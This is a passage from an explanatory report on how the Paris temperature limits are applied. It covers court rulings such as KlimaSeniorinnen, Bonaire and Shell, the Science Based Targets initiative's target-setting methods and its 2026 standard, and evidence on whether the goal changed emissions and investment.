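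The European Court of Human Rights took a different course in April 2024, in a case brought by KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women who argued that heatwaves endangered them in particular. The judges found, by 16 votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. They required governments to set a date for carbon neutrality and to quantify their remaining emissions until then, through a carbon budget or an equivalent method, but did not set a target themselves. Governments must also set intermediate targets, show whether they are meeting them and keep them up to date.

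Switzerland had argued that there was no accepted method for calculating a country's carbon budget. The judges rejected this argument and cited an estimate that Swiss plans allowed more emissions than even an equal share per person would. But they let the government choose the method, so a country can meet the duty to quantify its budget by setting a generous one.

Both chambers of the Swiss parliament responded by declaring that the country was already doing enough, and in August 2024 the government said that its revised climate laws met the court's requirements. The committee of European governments that supervises compliance was not satisfied and asked for more information in March 2025.

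South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled in August 2024 on a law with a gap much like Germany's. The law set a 2030 emissions target of 40% below the 2018 level and aimed for carbon neutrality in 2050, but it gave no figures for the years between. The court let the 2030 target stand. It ruled that the gap was unconstitutional because it shifted an excessive burden to the future, and gave the legislature until the end of February 2026 to supply the missing figures. In November 2025 the government announced a 2035 target of 53 to 61% below the 2018 level.

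### What the International Court of Justice made of 1.5°C

National judges could still be unsure which of the two Paris limits to apply. The United Nations General Assembly, led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, had asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, what international law requires of governments on climate change. The court replied unanimously in July 2025.

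The judges treated 1.5°C as the primary temperature goal of the Paris Agreement, despite the treaty's weaker wording. Treaty law allows judges to interpret a text in light of the parties' later agreements, and governments had adopted decisions focused on the lower limit at conferences in Glasgow in 2021 and Dubai in 2023. An international court had now partly supported the island governments that had called 1.5°C legally binding after Paris.

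The judges also held that each national pledge must reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and that together the pledges must be capable of achieving the temperature goal. A government must make a serious effort, but it does not automatically break the law if the world misses the goal. A government that does break the law may owe compensation to countries that can show the resulting harm. The judges gave no formula for dividing the budget, so a country can accept what they said about 1.5°C and still dispute its share.

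The opinion is not binding. It influences governments mainly when other courts adopt its reasoning, as one did six months later in a case about a Caribbean island.

### Bonaire and the remaining Dutch budget

Bonaire has been part of the Netherlands since 2010. Greenpeace and eight residents argued that the Dutch state had failed to protect the island, and on 28 January the Hague District Court (2026) largely agreed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Dutch Court Draws On ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2026) describes the ruling as one of the first in which a national court expressly relied on the ICJ's opinion. The firm also notes that the judges did not let the state excuse weak measures at home by pointing to other countries' inaction.

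Greenpeace had asked the court to order net-zero emissions within the Netherlands by 2040, according to Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars. It had also asked for net zero by 2030, counting Dutch-financed cuts abroad. The second demand resembles what a country with a negative share would owe. The judges ordered neither. They found the existing targets insufficient but did not say what would be enough.

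One problem was that the Dutch and global targets used different base years, which made them hard to compare. *Dutch State insufficiently protects Bonaire inhabitants against climate change*, a summary by the Dutch judiciary (De Rechtspraak), contrasts the Dutch goal of a 55% cut by 2030 from 1990 levels with the UN figure of 43% from 2019 levels. Dutch emissions in 2019 were about 18% below the 1990 level, so a 55% cut from 1990 is about 45% from 2019 (1 − 0.45 ÷ 0.82). The Netherlands therefore aimed for roughly the global average, which is less than most equity rules would require of a rich country. The goal was also not binding and did not fully cover international flights and shipping.

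The court gave the state 18 months, until 28 July 2027, to put binding emissions targets for the whole economy into law, with interim targets up to 2050. By then the state must also disclose how much the Netherlands can still emit. It has until 2030 to draw up and carry out a plan to adapt Bonaire to climate change. *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, confirms that the judges prescribed no specific emissions figures.

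The Dutch finance ministry has already calculated a national carbon budget for 2023–2024. Van Veldhoven-van der Meer and Karremans (2026), the ministers for climate and infrastructure, explained the method to parliament in July. The finance ministry took the IPCC's global budget for a 50% chance of staying within 1.5°C, divided it by population and left out historical emissions. The ministers did not commit themselves to these assumptions. Applying the same rule to the 130 billion tonnes that remained globally at the start of 2026 would give the Netherlands about 0.29 billion tonnes, less than three years of its current CO2 emissions.

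In September the climate minister wrote that the government would instead set the new targets first, guided by IPCC reports, and then calculate the remaining Dutch budget from them (Van Veldhoven-van der Meer, 2026). This largely defeats the purpose of a budget. If the budget is the sum of the emissions that the targets allow, even weak targets will always fit within it.

The Dutch government announced in April that it was appealing the ruling. In a letter to the senate, *Hoger beroep Klimaatzaak Greenpeace Bonaire* (2026), it objected that specialised UN agencies already regulate flights and shipping. Quell's *Government is not addressing Bonaire climate change ruling* (2026) reported that the Dutch broadcaster NOS had found the state was not acting on its obligations. The minister denied missing a deadline, because a corrected judgment in March had confirmed that the state had 18 months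 to disclose the budget.

The state also asked the appeal court to suspend the order. According to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*, the judges mostly refused on 24 November but allowed the government to leave international flights and shipping out of the targets for now. According to Mondaq's legal briefing *Hague District Court Rules The State Of The Netherlands Must Adopt Absolute*, a decision on the appeal itself is not expected before the end of 2027, months after the new targets are due.

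### A figure for one company

A company has an even weaker claim to a definite share of the budget than a country does, since no treaty mentions company emissions. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, nevertheless persuaded the Hague District Court in 2021 to order Shell to cut its CO2 emissions by 45% by 2030 from 2019 levels. The order included emissions from customers burning Shell's oil and gas, but Shell only had to make its best efforts to reduce those.

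The 45% was the IPCC's 2018 figure for the whole world, measured from 2010. Moving the starting year to 2019 made the order a little easier to meet than the IPCC's path, which required a cut of about half from 2019. The larger difficulty was that a global average does not show how much each company should cut. A firm that sells gas to replace coal might increase its own emissions while reducing the world's.

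The appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. Its judges agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce emissions, but The Daily Climate's *Shell wins appeal over carbon emission cuts in Dutch court* reports that they found no clear "social standard of care" requiring a 45% cut. They also thought that if Shell merely sold less fuel, other suppliers could sell to its customers instead.

Milieudefensie took the case to the Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026. Milieudefensie (2026) insists that the duty must include the 45% figure. According to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026), Shell told the court that lawmakers should set limits on companies. A judgment is expected in the second or third quarter of 2027, according to Chambers and Partners' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026). Milieudefensie has meanwhile started another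 case against Shell. Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation* describes the new case as part of a trend away from demanding abstract results and towards demanding specific, preventive conduct from individual companies.

Two other rulings in 2026 avoided the problem of shares by dealing with information or individual projects, since judges can decide that officials failed to count some emissions without deciding how many are too many. In June a Paris court decided that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from the oil and gas its customers burn, according to *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* (Sarliève, 2026). In November Norway's Supreme Court invalidated the production approvals for three oilfields. Green (2026) examines what that judgment requires of environmental impact assessments in *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back*, and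 finds both advances and setbacks.

### Are judges choosing policy?

The main objection to these rulings is that elected politicians should decide how fast a country cuts emissions and who pays. Every cut competes with other uses of money, and voters can remove a minister who gets the balance wrong but can't remove a judge. Tim Eicke, the only judge in Strasbourg to vote against the majority in KlimaSeniorinnen, thought his colleagues had gone well beyond what the human rights convention allowed.

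Judges reply that they are applying limits governments have already accepted. In Urgenda, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands argued that the Dutch constitution requires courts to apply the human rights convention and makes them responsible for "guarding the limits of the law". The government could still choose how to meet the 25% target. In the Bonaire case, the District Court held that it could order the state to adopt targets but could not prescribe the detailed content of a law. According to the law firm CMS, the judges did not require the state to go beyond what it had already promised at EU and UN level.

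How convincing this is depends on what the court ordered. Governments accepted a global temperature limit but deliberately left open how to share the effort of meeting it. A judge who turns that limit into a percentage for one country makes a choice those governments avoided. Urgenda is open to this criticism. The Netherlands had endorsed a range for industrialised countries as a group, but its EU target for 2020 was 20%, and the court relied on the range rather than the EU target. The 2021 order against Shell is more vulnerable, because the company had not accepted any such limit and the IPCC had not meant the 45% figure to apply to individual firms.

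The German and South Korean rulings are easier to defend. Both courts left the 2030 targets in place and objected to laws that set an end point without specifying how the country would reach it. The rulings also protect democratic choice, since voters in 2035 will have few options if voters in 2025 have used up the carbon budget.

European judges increasingly ask a government to publish its own carbon budget and explain its choice. This makes it harder to accuse the judges of making policy, but it also lets the state choose a lenient rule or, as the Dutch minister proposes, work backwards from its targets. To prevent that, a court would eventually have to say which ways of sharing the global budget are unreasonable, and it would again face the objection that it was making policy.

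Litigation also reaches only some of the countries that matter. The Netherlands, Germany, Belgium, Switzerland and South Korea together emit about 3% of the world's CO2. No court has ordered China, the United States or India to meet a national target, and those three emit about half of the total.

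## Turning a global limit into company targets: the Science Based Targets initiative

More than 11,000 companies have set emissions targets based on the Paris limits without a court order. They used the methods of the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a UK charity that writes rules for company targets and checks the ones submitted to it. The SBTi calls a target science-based if it considers the target consistent with a temperature limit. But science alone cannot determine a company's share of the carbon budget, just as it cannot determine a country's, so the SBTi's rules also involve a choice about how to divide the effort.

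### From a commitment to a validated target

Five organisations founded the SBTi in 2015: the UN Global Compact, the We Mean Business Coalition, the World Resources Institute, the conservation group WWF, and CDP, which collects environmental data from companies. The SBTi became a separate charity in 2023, and its subsidiary, SBTi Services, now validates targets for a fee. SBTi's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024) puts its income at $28.5 million from June 2023 to December 2024. About three-quarters came from grants and the rest from fees. According to ESG Post's *Bezos Earth Fund ends funding for Science Based Targets Initiative*, the IKEA Foundation is its largest current backer.

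A company can begin by publicly committing to set a target within 24 months. It then adds up its emissions in a base year, calculates a target by one of the approved methods and submits it to SBTi Services. If the target passes, the SBTi lists it on a public dashboard, and the company reports its progress every year.

Companies sort their emissions into three scopes. For a steelmaker, scope 1 is what comes out of its own furnaces. Scope 2 is the emissions from generating the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 is everything else along the supply chain, from mining the iron ore to the customers' use of the steel. Under the rules most companies have used so far, a company needs a scope 3 target only if scope 3 exceeds 40% of its total emissions, and the target must cover two-thirds of scope 3.

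The scopes overlap between companies. A power station's emissions are its scope 1, the scope 2 of a steelmaker that buys its electricity, and the scope 3 of a carmaker that buys the steel. This gives three companies a reason to cut the same tonne of CO2, but it also means nobody can simply add up company targets to estimate global emissions.

### Two ways to divide the effort

The simpler method is absolute contraction, in which every company cuts emissions at the same rate. For 1.5°C the minimum is 4.2% of base-year emissions each year, or 42% between 2020 and 2030. Cutting that amount every year brings emissions to zero in about 24 years. If the whole world had done this from 2020, it would have emitted a total of about 500 billion tonnes of CO2, which equals the IPCC's 2021 budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C.

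The other method allows for the fact that some industries can cut emissions faster than others. Oskar Krabbe and colleagues published it in *Nature Climate Change* in 2015 as the Sectoral Decarbonization Approach. They started from a global scenario that gives each sector a pathway for its emissions intensity, meaning its emissions per unit of output. All companies in a sector converge on the same intensity by 2050:

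company's intensity in a given year = d × p × m + sector's intensity in 2050

- d is the company's intensity in the base year minus the sector's intensity in 2050.
- p is the fraction of the sector's own improvement that still lies ahead. It falls from 1 in the base year to 0 in 2050.
- m is the company's market share in the base year divided by its market share in the given year.

A hypothetical steelmaker produced 10 million tonnes of steel in 2020 and emitted 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, or 20 million tonnes in all. It plans to produce 12.5 million tonnes of steel in 2030. In this example, the steel industry's total output stays the same, and its average intensity must fall from 1.8 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel in 2020 to 1.2 in 2030 and 0.2 in 2050.

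1. d is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8.
2. p is (1.2 − 0.2) ÷ (1.8 − 0.2) = 0.625.
3. m is 10 ÷ 12.5 = 0.8, because the industry's output has not changed.
4. The target for 2030 is 1.8 × 0.625 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.1 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel.

At 12.5 million tonnes of steel, the company may emit 13.75 million tonnes of CO2. Absolute contraction would allow it only 11.6 million. The table compares it with the same company without the growth, and with a cleaner rival that emits 0.6 tonnes per tonne of steel:

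| Steelmaker | Emissions in 2020 (million tonnes of CO2) | 2030 target, absolute contraction | 2030 target, sectoral method |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-emitting, output up by a quarter | 20 | 11.6 | 13.75 |
| High-emitting, same output | 20 | 11.6 | 13.25 |
| Low-emitting, same output | 6 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The sectoral method is less strict for all three because steel is hard to make without coal, and the scenario has other sectors, such as electricity, cutting faster to compensate. It also requires a larger cut from the high-emitting company than from its cleaner rival, 34% compared with 25% if their output stays the same.

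The market-share term keeps the companies' targets in line with the sector's total. If the high-emitting company grows by 2.5 million tonnes of steel, it can emit only 0.5 million tonnes of extra CO2, because the formula allows new output at the 2050 intensity. If every steelmaker used the method and their combined output forecasts matched the industry's actual output, their emissions would add up exactly to the sector pathway. In practice, each company forecasts its own growth, and more than one may expect to gain market share.

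Absolute contraction has a different gap because it does not account for new companies. The targets of existing companies add up to a 42% cut, but a company founded in 2025 has no 2020 emissions to cut from, so whatever it emits adds to the total. The total also rises if each company picks whichever method is easier for it. Anders Bjørn, Shannon Lloyd and Damon Matthews tested seven methods in 2021 by comparing the sum of the resulting targets with the emissions that a global pathway allowed, and found that the two did not always match.

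### Who has signed up

The number of companies with validated targets rose from 4,200 at the end of 2023 to more than 6,900 a year later. Ethical Marketing News' *Corporate climate target-setting up 40% in 2025* reports the SBTi's count at the end of 2025 as 9,764. The figure of more than 11,000 comes from *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* by Watson (2026), the SBTi's head of corporate standards.

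In January 2023, companies with a target or a commitment to set one made up more than a third of the world's stock market value, according to *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* (Sun, Jia and Oliva, 2025). Their share of the world's direct emissions was probably smaller. Sun and her co-authors found that among companies of similar size and profitability, those with higher emissions were less likely to set a science-based target. The SBTi also restricts which fossil fuel companies can take part, and in 2025 it paused work on a standard for oil and gas after Shell and others reportedly withdrew.

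### Do companies with targets cut their emissions faster?

The SBTi has reported that companies with its targets cut emissions more between 2015 and 2021 than companies without them. This is weak evidence that the targets caused the cuts, because companies that were already cutting their emissions have the most to gain from a certificate. Sun and colleagues cite two studies that suggest this kind of self-selection. Freiberg and colleagues found that companies with a record of ambitious targets were more likely to adopt science-based ones, although they also invested more in cutting carbon afterwards. Giesekam and colleagues found that companies had met many targets within the year of approval, and asked whether the SBTi had inspired action or rewarded past achievement.

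Sun and colleagues tried to separate the two. They matched 377 companies that had validated targets with 377 that had none but were similar in revenue, workforce, profit margin, environmental rating and emissions. They compared how the two groups' scope 1 and 2 emissions changed between 2011 and 2021.

In the simplest version of the analysis, adopting a target lowered emissions by about 10%. Adjusting also for company size, profit and environmental rating reduced the estimate to about 9%, which was no longer statistically significant. Stricter matching left only 172 companies with targets and again gave an estimate of about 9%, this time statistically significant. The data are therefore at least as consistent with a modest effect as with no effect.

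The estimated effect also grew with time, to roughly half of emissions in the fifth year, but that figure is based on six companies. Most of the others had adopted their targets in 2020 or 2021, too late for the data to show much. The cleanest fifth or quarter of companies in each industry improved more than the rest after adopting a target. The highest emitters showed no measurable improvement, though cuts by them would matter most.

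All of this depends on what companies count as a cut, and scope 2 emissions are the easiest to understate. Suppose a steelmaker buys a billion kilowatt-hours of electricity from a grid that emits half a kilogram of CO2 for each. Its scope 2 emissions are 500,000 tonnes. Accounting rules let it report zero if it buys renewable energy certificates, which are tradable proofs that a wind farm or dam somewhere generated the same amount of power. If the wind farm or dam would have run anyway, buying the certificates does not reduce emissions.

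In 2022 Bjørn, Lloyd, Matthews and Matthew Brander examined 115 companies with science-based targets. By the companies' own figures, their combined scope 2 emissions fell between 2015 and 2019 at a rate in line with 1.5°C. With the certificates excluded, the fall was too slow for 1.5°C and barely fast enough for "well below 2°C". The researchers estimated that if companies kept buying certificates at this rate, 42% of their promised scope 2 cuts would not happen in the real world. Sun and colleagues also measured scope 2, so certificates may account for part of the effect they found.

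Companies seem to face few consequences for missing an emissions target. In 2025, Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu reported on 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Not all of the targets were science-based. Of these companies, 9% missed their targets and another 31% stopped mentioning them. The researchers found no significant reaction to the failures from the stock market or the press, although the press had treated the companies more favourably when they announced the targets.

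### Missed deadlines and carbon credits in 2024

The SBTi does penalise companies that promise a target and then fail to submit one in time. In March 2024 it marked the net-zero commitments of 239 such companies as removed. Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart were among them, though all three still had approved near-term targets. The removals made headlines, which suggests that a public deadline with a named list has some force. But companies that had never promised a target faced no penalty.

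SBTi reports that more than half of the businesses it surveyed called scope 3 emissions, which come from suppliers and customers, a major barrier to setting a net-zero target. A steelmaker, for example, can rebuild its own furnace but has little say over a supplier's mine on another continent.

To get around the problem, the board of trustees announced on 9 April 2024 that it intended to let companies count environmental certificates, including carbon credits, towards their scope 3 targets. A carbon credit represents a tonne of CO2 that somebody else has removed from the air or avoided emitting, for example by not clearing a forest. Several SBTi teams protested in a letter, which leaked within days.

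The trustees' idea had some merit, because credits can fund cheap emissions cuts that a company could never reach through its suppliers, but the opponents had the stronger argument. Studies had found that many forest credits represented no real cut. Even a perfect credit lets a company count a tonne of emissions avoided elsewhere in place of a tonne it would otherwise have to cut itself, and reaching net zero requires both cuts.

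Critics also accused the Bezos Earth Fund, a large donor that favoured carbon markets, of pressing the trustees to relax the rules. The fund had pledged $18 million in 2021, and ESG Post reports that it made its last payment in November 2023, five months before the announcement. The SBTi did not ask for more money. Its chief executive, Luiz Amaral, resigned in July 2024, citing personal reasons.

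### The new standard

The dispute broke out just as the SBTi began revising its main set of rules, the Corporate Net-Zero Standard. The revision took two years and two public consultations. The SBTi published Version 2.0 on 11 June 2026 and expects to validate targets against it from early 2027, but companies can use the old rules until 31 January 2028. SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026) describes the differences, of which these matter most:

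| Subject | Old rules | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Scopes 1 and 2 | One combined target | A separate target for each |
| Scope 2 emissions targets | Certificates could lower the figure | Based on the actual emissions of the local grid |
| Scope 3 coverage | A fixed percentage of emissions | Each category that makes up at least 5% |
| End of a target period | No required assessment | An assessment of progress, which larger companies must have checked by a third party |
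| Removing CO2 from the air before net zero | Recommended | Compulsory for larger companies from 2035 |

"Larger" here mostly means annual turnover above €50 million in rich countries or €450 million in poorer ones, according to SBTi's *Welcome to the Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0 website*. Smaller companies no longer need a scope 3 target.

The change to scope 2 answers much of Bjørn and his colleagues' objection, since a steelmaker can no longer set an emissions target that assumes its certificates have cut the grid's emissions. But it can set a target for the share of its electricity that comes from low-carbon sources, and certificates still count towards that. They must come from the same power system as the electricity the company uses, and from plants no more than 15 years old.

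The SBTi considered a stricter test that would require companies to match their electricity use with clean generation hour by hour, so a company could not count solar power generated at noon towards a furnace that runs at midnight. It made the test optional, but large electricity users must report how they perform on it. NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) calls the decision a missed opportunity to increase demand for low-carbon electricity.

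On scope 3, the trustees got part of what they had wanted in 2024. A company should first cut emissions at the source. If it can show that something outside its control prevents this, it may pay for cuts elsewhere in the system it buys from, or in the wider sector, and claim them with certificates. National Law Review's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0* mentions "book-and-claim", in which a buyer pays for low-carbon steel and claims its benefit even if the steel goes to another customer. This is easier to defend than a forest credit because the money at least goes to the industry that causes the emissions.

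Companies now have to pursue their targets on a "best-efforts" basis, much as the Dutch court required of Shell in 2021 for its customers' emissions. Watson explains that companies must use every available means to cut emissions and deal with obstacles as they arise. This standard is realistic for scope 3 emissions, but it makes failure harder to identify because a company that misses its target can say that it tried.

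NewClimate Institute worries that, with so many options, validation may no longer distinguish an ambitious target from one that barely meets the requirements. That would make targets harder to compare, and comparability is the main reason for having a common standard. If one steelmaker has a target in tonnes, another has a schedule for replacing furnaces, and a third has a target for the percentage of its suppliers "in transition", an investor is almost back to comparing promises that each company designed for itself.

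### Who pays, and who keeps the emissions

The SBTi writes the standard, owns the company that applies it, SBTi Services, and earns money each time the standard is applied. Fees were about 25% of its income in the accounts to December 2024. Excluding a one-off grant of $10.2 million, the share was about 38%, even though SBTi Services had traded for only six months. An organisation that depends on fees has a reason to avoid strict rules, because they drive some customers away.

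Donors may also have interests. SBTi's *How we are funded* lists the steelmaker ArcelorMittal and the cement maker Lafarge Holcim among past funders of specific projects. This type of funding pays for sector guidance and updates to standards. SBTi states on the same page that money from companies "has no influence on decisions surrounding their targets".

The SBTi's structure partly supports this reply. A separate Technical Council reviews and approves the standards, though the trustees appoint its members. A subsidiary with its own staff does the validation, but its earnings help support the charity. None of this shows that a fee or a grant has ever bought an approval. The more likely danger is that each revision makes the rules a little easier for the companies that pay.

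Critics also say absolute contraction is unfair. It lets the high-emitting steelmaker in the table keep 11.6 million tonnes in 2030 and its cleaner rival only 3.5 million, although both make the same amount of steel. The critics call this grandfathering, because the companies that polluted most in the past receive the largest allowances, as countries would if the world's budget were divided by current emissions. An Indian steelmaker that is building its first modern plants gets the same percentage target as a German one that has been emitting for a century.

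Equal shares per person, the usual alternative for countries, make no sense for companies. The sectoral method is a fair compromise for products uniform enough to compare, such as steel and cement, because it eventually brings every producer to the same emissions intensity, but it does not help with supermarkets or banks. Version 2.0 makes allowances for smaller companies and those in poorer countries, mostly by reducing their scope 3 and reporting duties, but they still need a target for all their direct emissions.

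The new standard may also have loosened the link to 1.5°C. It replaces historical base years with a base year drawn from the most recent data, and under its absolute method emissions fall in a straight line from there to a small remainder. For the world as a whole, a straight line from 2026 to zero in 2050 now fits a limit of 1.7°C rather than 1.5°C, so the new targets share the weakness of governments' net-zero dates. The SBTi's trustees list a recalibrated carbon budget among the organisation's main risks, and they plan to respond by having the research team stay close to the IPCC.

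## Whether the Paris goal changed emissions, investment and expectations

Sun and colleagues could compare companies with targets to similar ones without. Nobody can do this for the Paris goal, because almost every government adopted it on the same day. Solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper after 2015, which would have slowed emissions somewhat anyway. Solar prices had been falling for decades before then, partly because Germany subsidised panels and Chinese companies built factories to supply them. Climate policy therefore helped make the technology cheap, but much of that policy predated the treaty.

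The treaty that set the goal also requires countries to submit pledges every five years, and these pledges might have had the same effects without any temperature limit, or with the 2°C limit alone.

Comparing emissions since 2015 with earlier forecasts can show whether anything changed, but not why. Share prices can react within days, too soon for a fall in factory running costs to explain the change. The most useful evidence on whether the number itself mattered is a decision that fits 1.5°C but not 2°C. Net-zero dates are an example, since CO2 emissions reach net zero around 2050 in the IPCC's 1.5°C scenarios and about twenty years later in its 2°C scenarios.

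### Projected warming, 2015 to 2026

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares emissions with the Paris limits every year. According to Mail & Guardian, UNEP's October 2026 report projects warming in 2100 of 2.8°C under current policies, 2.6°C if countries also carry out their pledges, and 2.1°C if they meet their net-zero targets too. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces the report's summary.

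UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) puts the warming projected at the time of the Paris conference at 3 to 3.5°C. UNEP's 2015 edition gave that range assuming countries carried out their first pledges, so today's 2.6°C is the fairer comparison. Climate Action Tracker's separate series gives central estimates, whereas UNEP gives the level that warming has a two-in-three chance of staying below.

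| Projected warming in 2100 (°C) | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP, current policies | – | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| UNEP, pledges | 3–3.5 | 2.6–2.8 | 2.3–2.5 | 2.6 |
| Climate Action Tracker, current policies | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Climate Action Tracker, pledges | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Climate Action Tracker's projection of warming under current policies has fallen by 0.9°C since 2015, but its projection under governments' pledges has fallen by only 0.1°C. Governments have come much closer to doing what they promised in Paris, but have not promised much more.

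Most of the recent changes in the table have little to do with climate action. UNEP attributed 0.1°C of the 2025 improvement to changes in its methods, and warned that the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C. The figure for pledges rose again in 2026. In Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*, the report's co-author Anne Olhoff attributes the rise to the withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions. Climate Action Tracker's estimate fell to 2.6°C in 2025, mostly because of a new treatment of China's figures, according to The Independent's *Relentless rise in carbon pollution from fossil fuels slightly dampens climate-fighting hopes* (2025). It was back at 2.7°C a year later.

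The long-term fall is too large to be explained by method alone. In 2023 the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that energy-related CO2 emissions in 2030 would be about 7.5 billion tonnes lower than in a scenario based on the policies of 2015. It attributed about four-fifths of the difference to solar power (about 3 billion tonnes), wind (2 billion) and electric cars (1 billion). GeekWeek's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026), a Polish news article on the UNEP report, says that since 2015 clean energy capacity has grown three times as fast as forecasters expected, and solar capacity seven times as fast.

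Slower economic growth also lowers emissions projections, and its effect is easy to mistake for that of climate policy. If the world economy grows by 3% a year instead of the forecast 3.5%, it is almost 5% smaller after ten years. With the same emissions per dollar, that means about 2 billion tonnes less CO2 a year. Economists' growth forecasts are commonly off by half a percentage point or more.

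Policy is the hardest part to measure because it also works through the other two. For example, the IEA's breakdown counts solar panels bought because of a subsidy as solar power. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Annika Stechemesser, Nicolas Koch and colleagues looked for policy's direct effect by searching the emissions records of 41 countries from 1998 to 2022 for sudden drops that followed any of 1,500 climate policies. They found 63 such drops, which together amounted to 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes. This total is probably too low, because the method misses policies that work gradually, as most subsidies for new technology do.

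Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser used a broader method and found a much larger effect. They compared emissions with the number of climate laws in 133 countries between 1999 and 2016, and estimated that the laws lowered global CO2 emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tonnes. Governments had passed nearly all of those laws before the Paris Agreement took effect. National policy can clearly cut emissions, but it did so before governments agreed on 1.5°C.

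### What past trends predicted

Adrian Raftery, a statistician at the University of Washington, and his colleagues avoided judging individual policies. In a 2017 paper in *Nature Climate Change* they split each country's emissions into three factors:

emissions = population × income per person × CO2 per dollar of income

They used data from 1960 to 2010 to estimate how each factor tends to change and how much it varies. They then simulated many possible futures for every country and converted the total emissions into warming. Their central estimate for 2100 was 3.2°C, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 4.9°C. They put the chance of staying below 2°C at 5% and below 1.5°C at 1%.

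Peiran Liu and Raftery updated the analysis in 2021. They estimated that the chance of staying below 2°C was still 5% if existing trends continued. It rose to 26% if every country met its first Paris pledge and kept cutting emissions at the same rate after 2030, and to 18% if every country except the United States did so. They thought the largest emitters were unlikely to meet their pledges, giving the United States a 2% chance and China 16%.

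The model assumes that old trends will continue, so it is poor at predicting sharp breaks from them, and solar power has since broken several. But it shows that by about 2020 little had changed that a statistician could not have predicted before Paris. It also shows how much difference the promises would make if governments kept them.

### Emissions since 2015, and the year of the Iran conflict

Greenhouse gas emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). If the earlier rate had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been nearly 64 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent instead of 58.4 billion.

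The slowdown in emissions growth began before any government could have acted on the Paris Agreement, which was adopted in December 2015. Fossil CO2 emissions hardly grew in 2014 and 2015, mainly because China's coal use had stopped rising. The slowdown also looks larger if land use is included. The Global Carbon Project reports that total CO2 emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, partly because emissions from deforestation and other land use fell. Fossil CO2 alone grew by 0.9% a year, according to The Straits Times' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026).

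The global average also hides large differences between countries. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their greenhouse gas emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Nearly all of these countries share the Paris Agreement's temperature goal, so the goal alone cannot explain the difference.

The United States has left the treaty, but so far weather and fuel prices have affected its emissions more visibly than leaving has. Its greenhouse gas emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's, but the Global Carbon Project expects its fossil CO2 emissions to fall by 1.3% in 2026. Plumer (2026), in *The Iran War Unexpectedly Drove Down Carbon Emissions This Year*, attributes the 2025 rise in coal use to a cold winter and expensive gas, and notes that the rise has largely reversed. Wind and solar power have kept growing despite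 President Trump's attempts to slow them.

The 0.4% fall in fossil CO2 expected for 2026 would be the first since the pandemic. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) links it to the Iran conflict, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and drove up the price of oil. Judith Hauck, one of the Global Carbon Project's scientists, gave an approximate breakdown in Live Science's *Iran war helps fuel global drop in fossil fuel emissions* (2026):

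1. Growing demand for energy would by itself have added about 0.8 billion tonnes of CO2.
2. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles offset about two-thirds of that, leaving a rise of roughly 0.3 billion.
3. Emissions are instead falling by about 0.15 billion, so the energy crisis must account for the remaining 0.4 billion or so.

Without the conflict, emissions would therefore have risen by about 0.7%, in line with the slight rise analysts had expected. Clean technology still prevented more CO2 emissions than the war did. The war also increased some emissions, because countries short of oil and gas burned more coal.

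Glen Peters, another of the project's scientists, cites the sudden drop in oil use as evidence that the Iran war caused it. If electric cars were responsible, he told La Nación (*Heat-trapping carbon pollution drops, but scientists cite the Iran war*, 2026), oil emissions would level off and then decline slowly. Instead, they were still rising before they dropped by about 2%. Emissions also fell in 2009 and 2020 but recovered each time, and Corinne Le Quéré of the University of East Anglia expects them to recover again once oil supplies return to normal.

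Niklas Höhne of the NewClimate Institute believes that the switch to electric vehicles, especially in Asia, is permanent and that global emissions are at or near their peak. But Malte Meinshausen points out that oil producers outside the Gulf have made enormous profits from the crisis and are using them to look for more oil.

### Did investors respond to the goal or to prices?

Some investment has clearly shifted to renewable energy. UNEP, using IEA figures, reports that renewables attracted about $450 billion in 2024, more than any other part of the energy sector, and have supplied more than three-quarters of new power capacity since 2020.

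In its *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026), the Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of energy companies, manufacturers and banks, attributes the growth to clean technologies that increasingly make economic sense compared with fossil fuels. It finds rapid progress only in sectors where the economics are already favourable.

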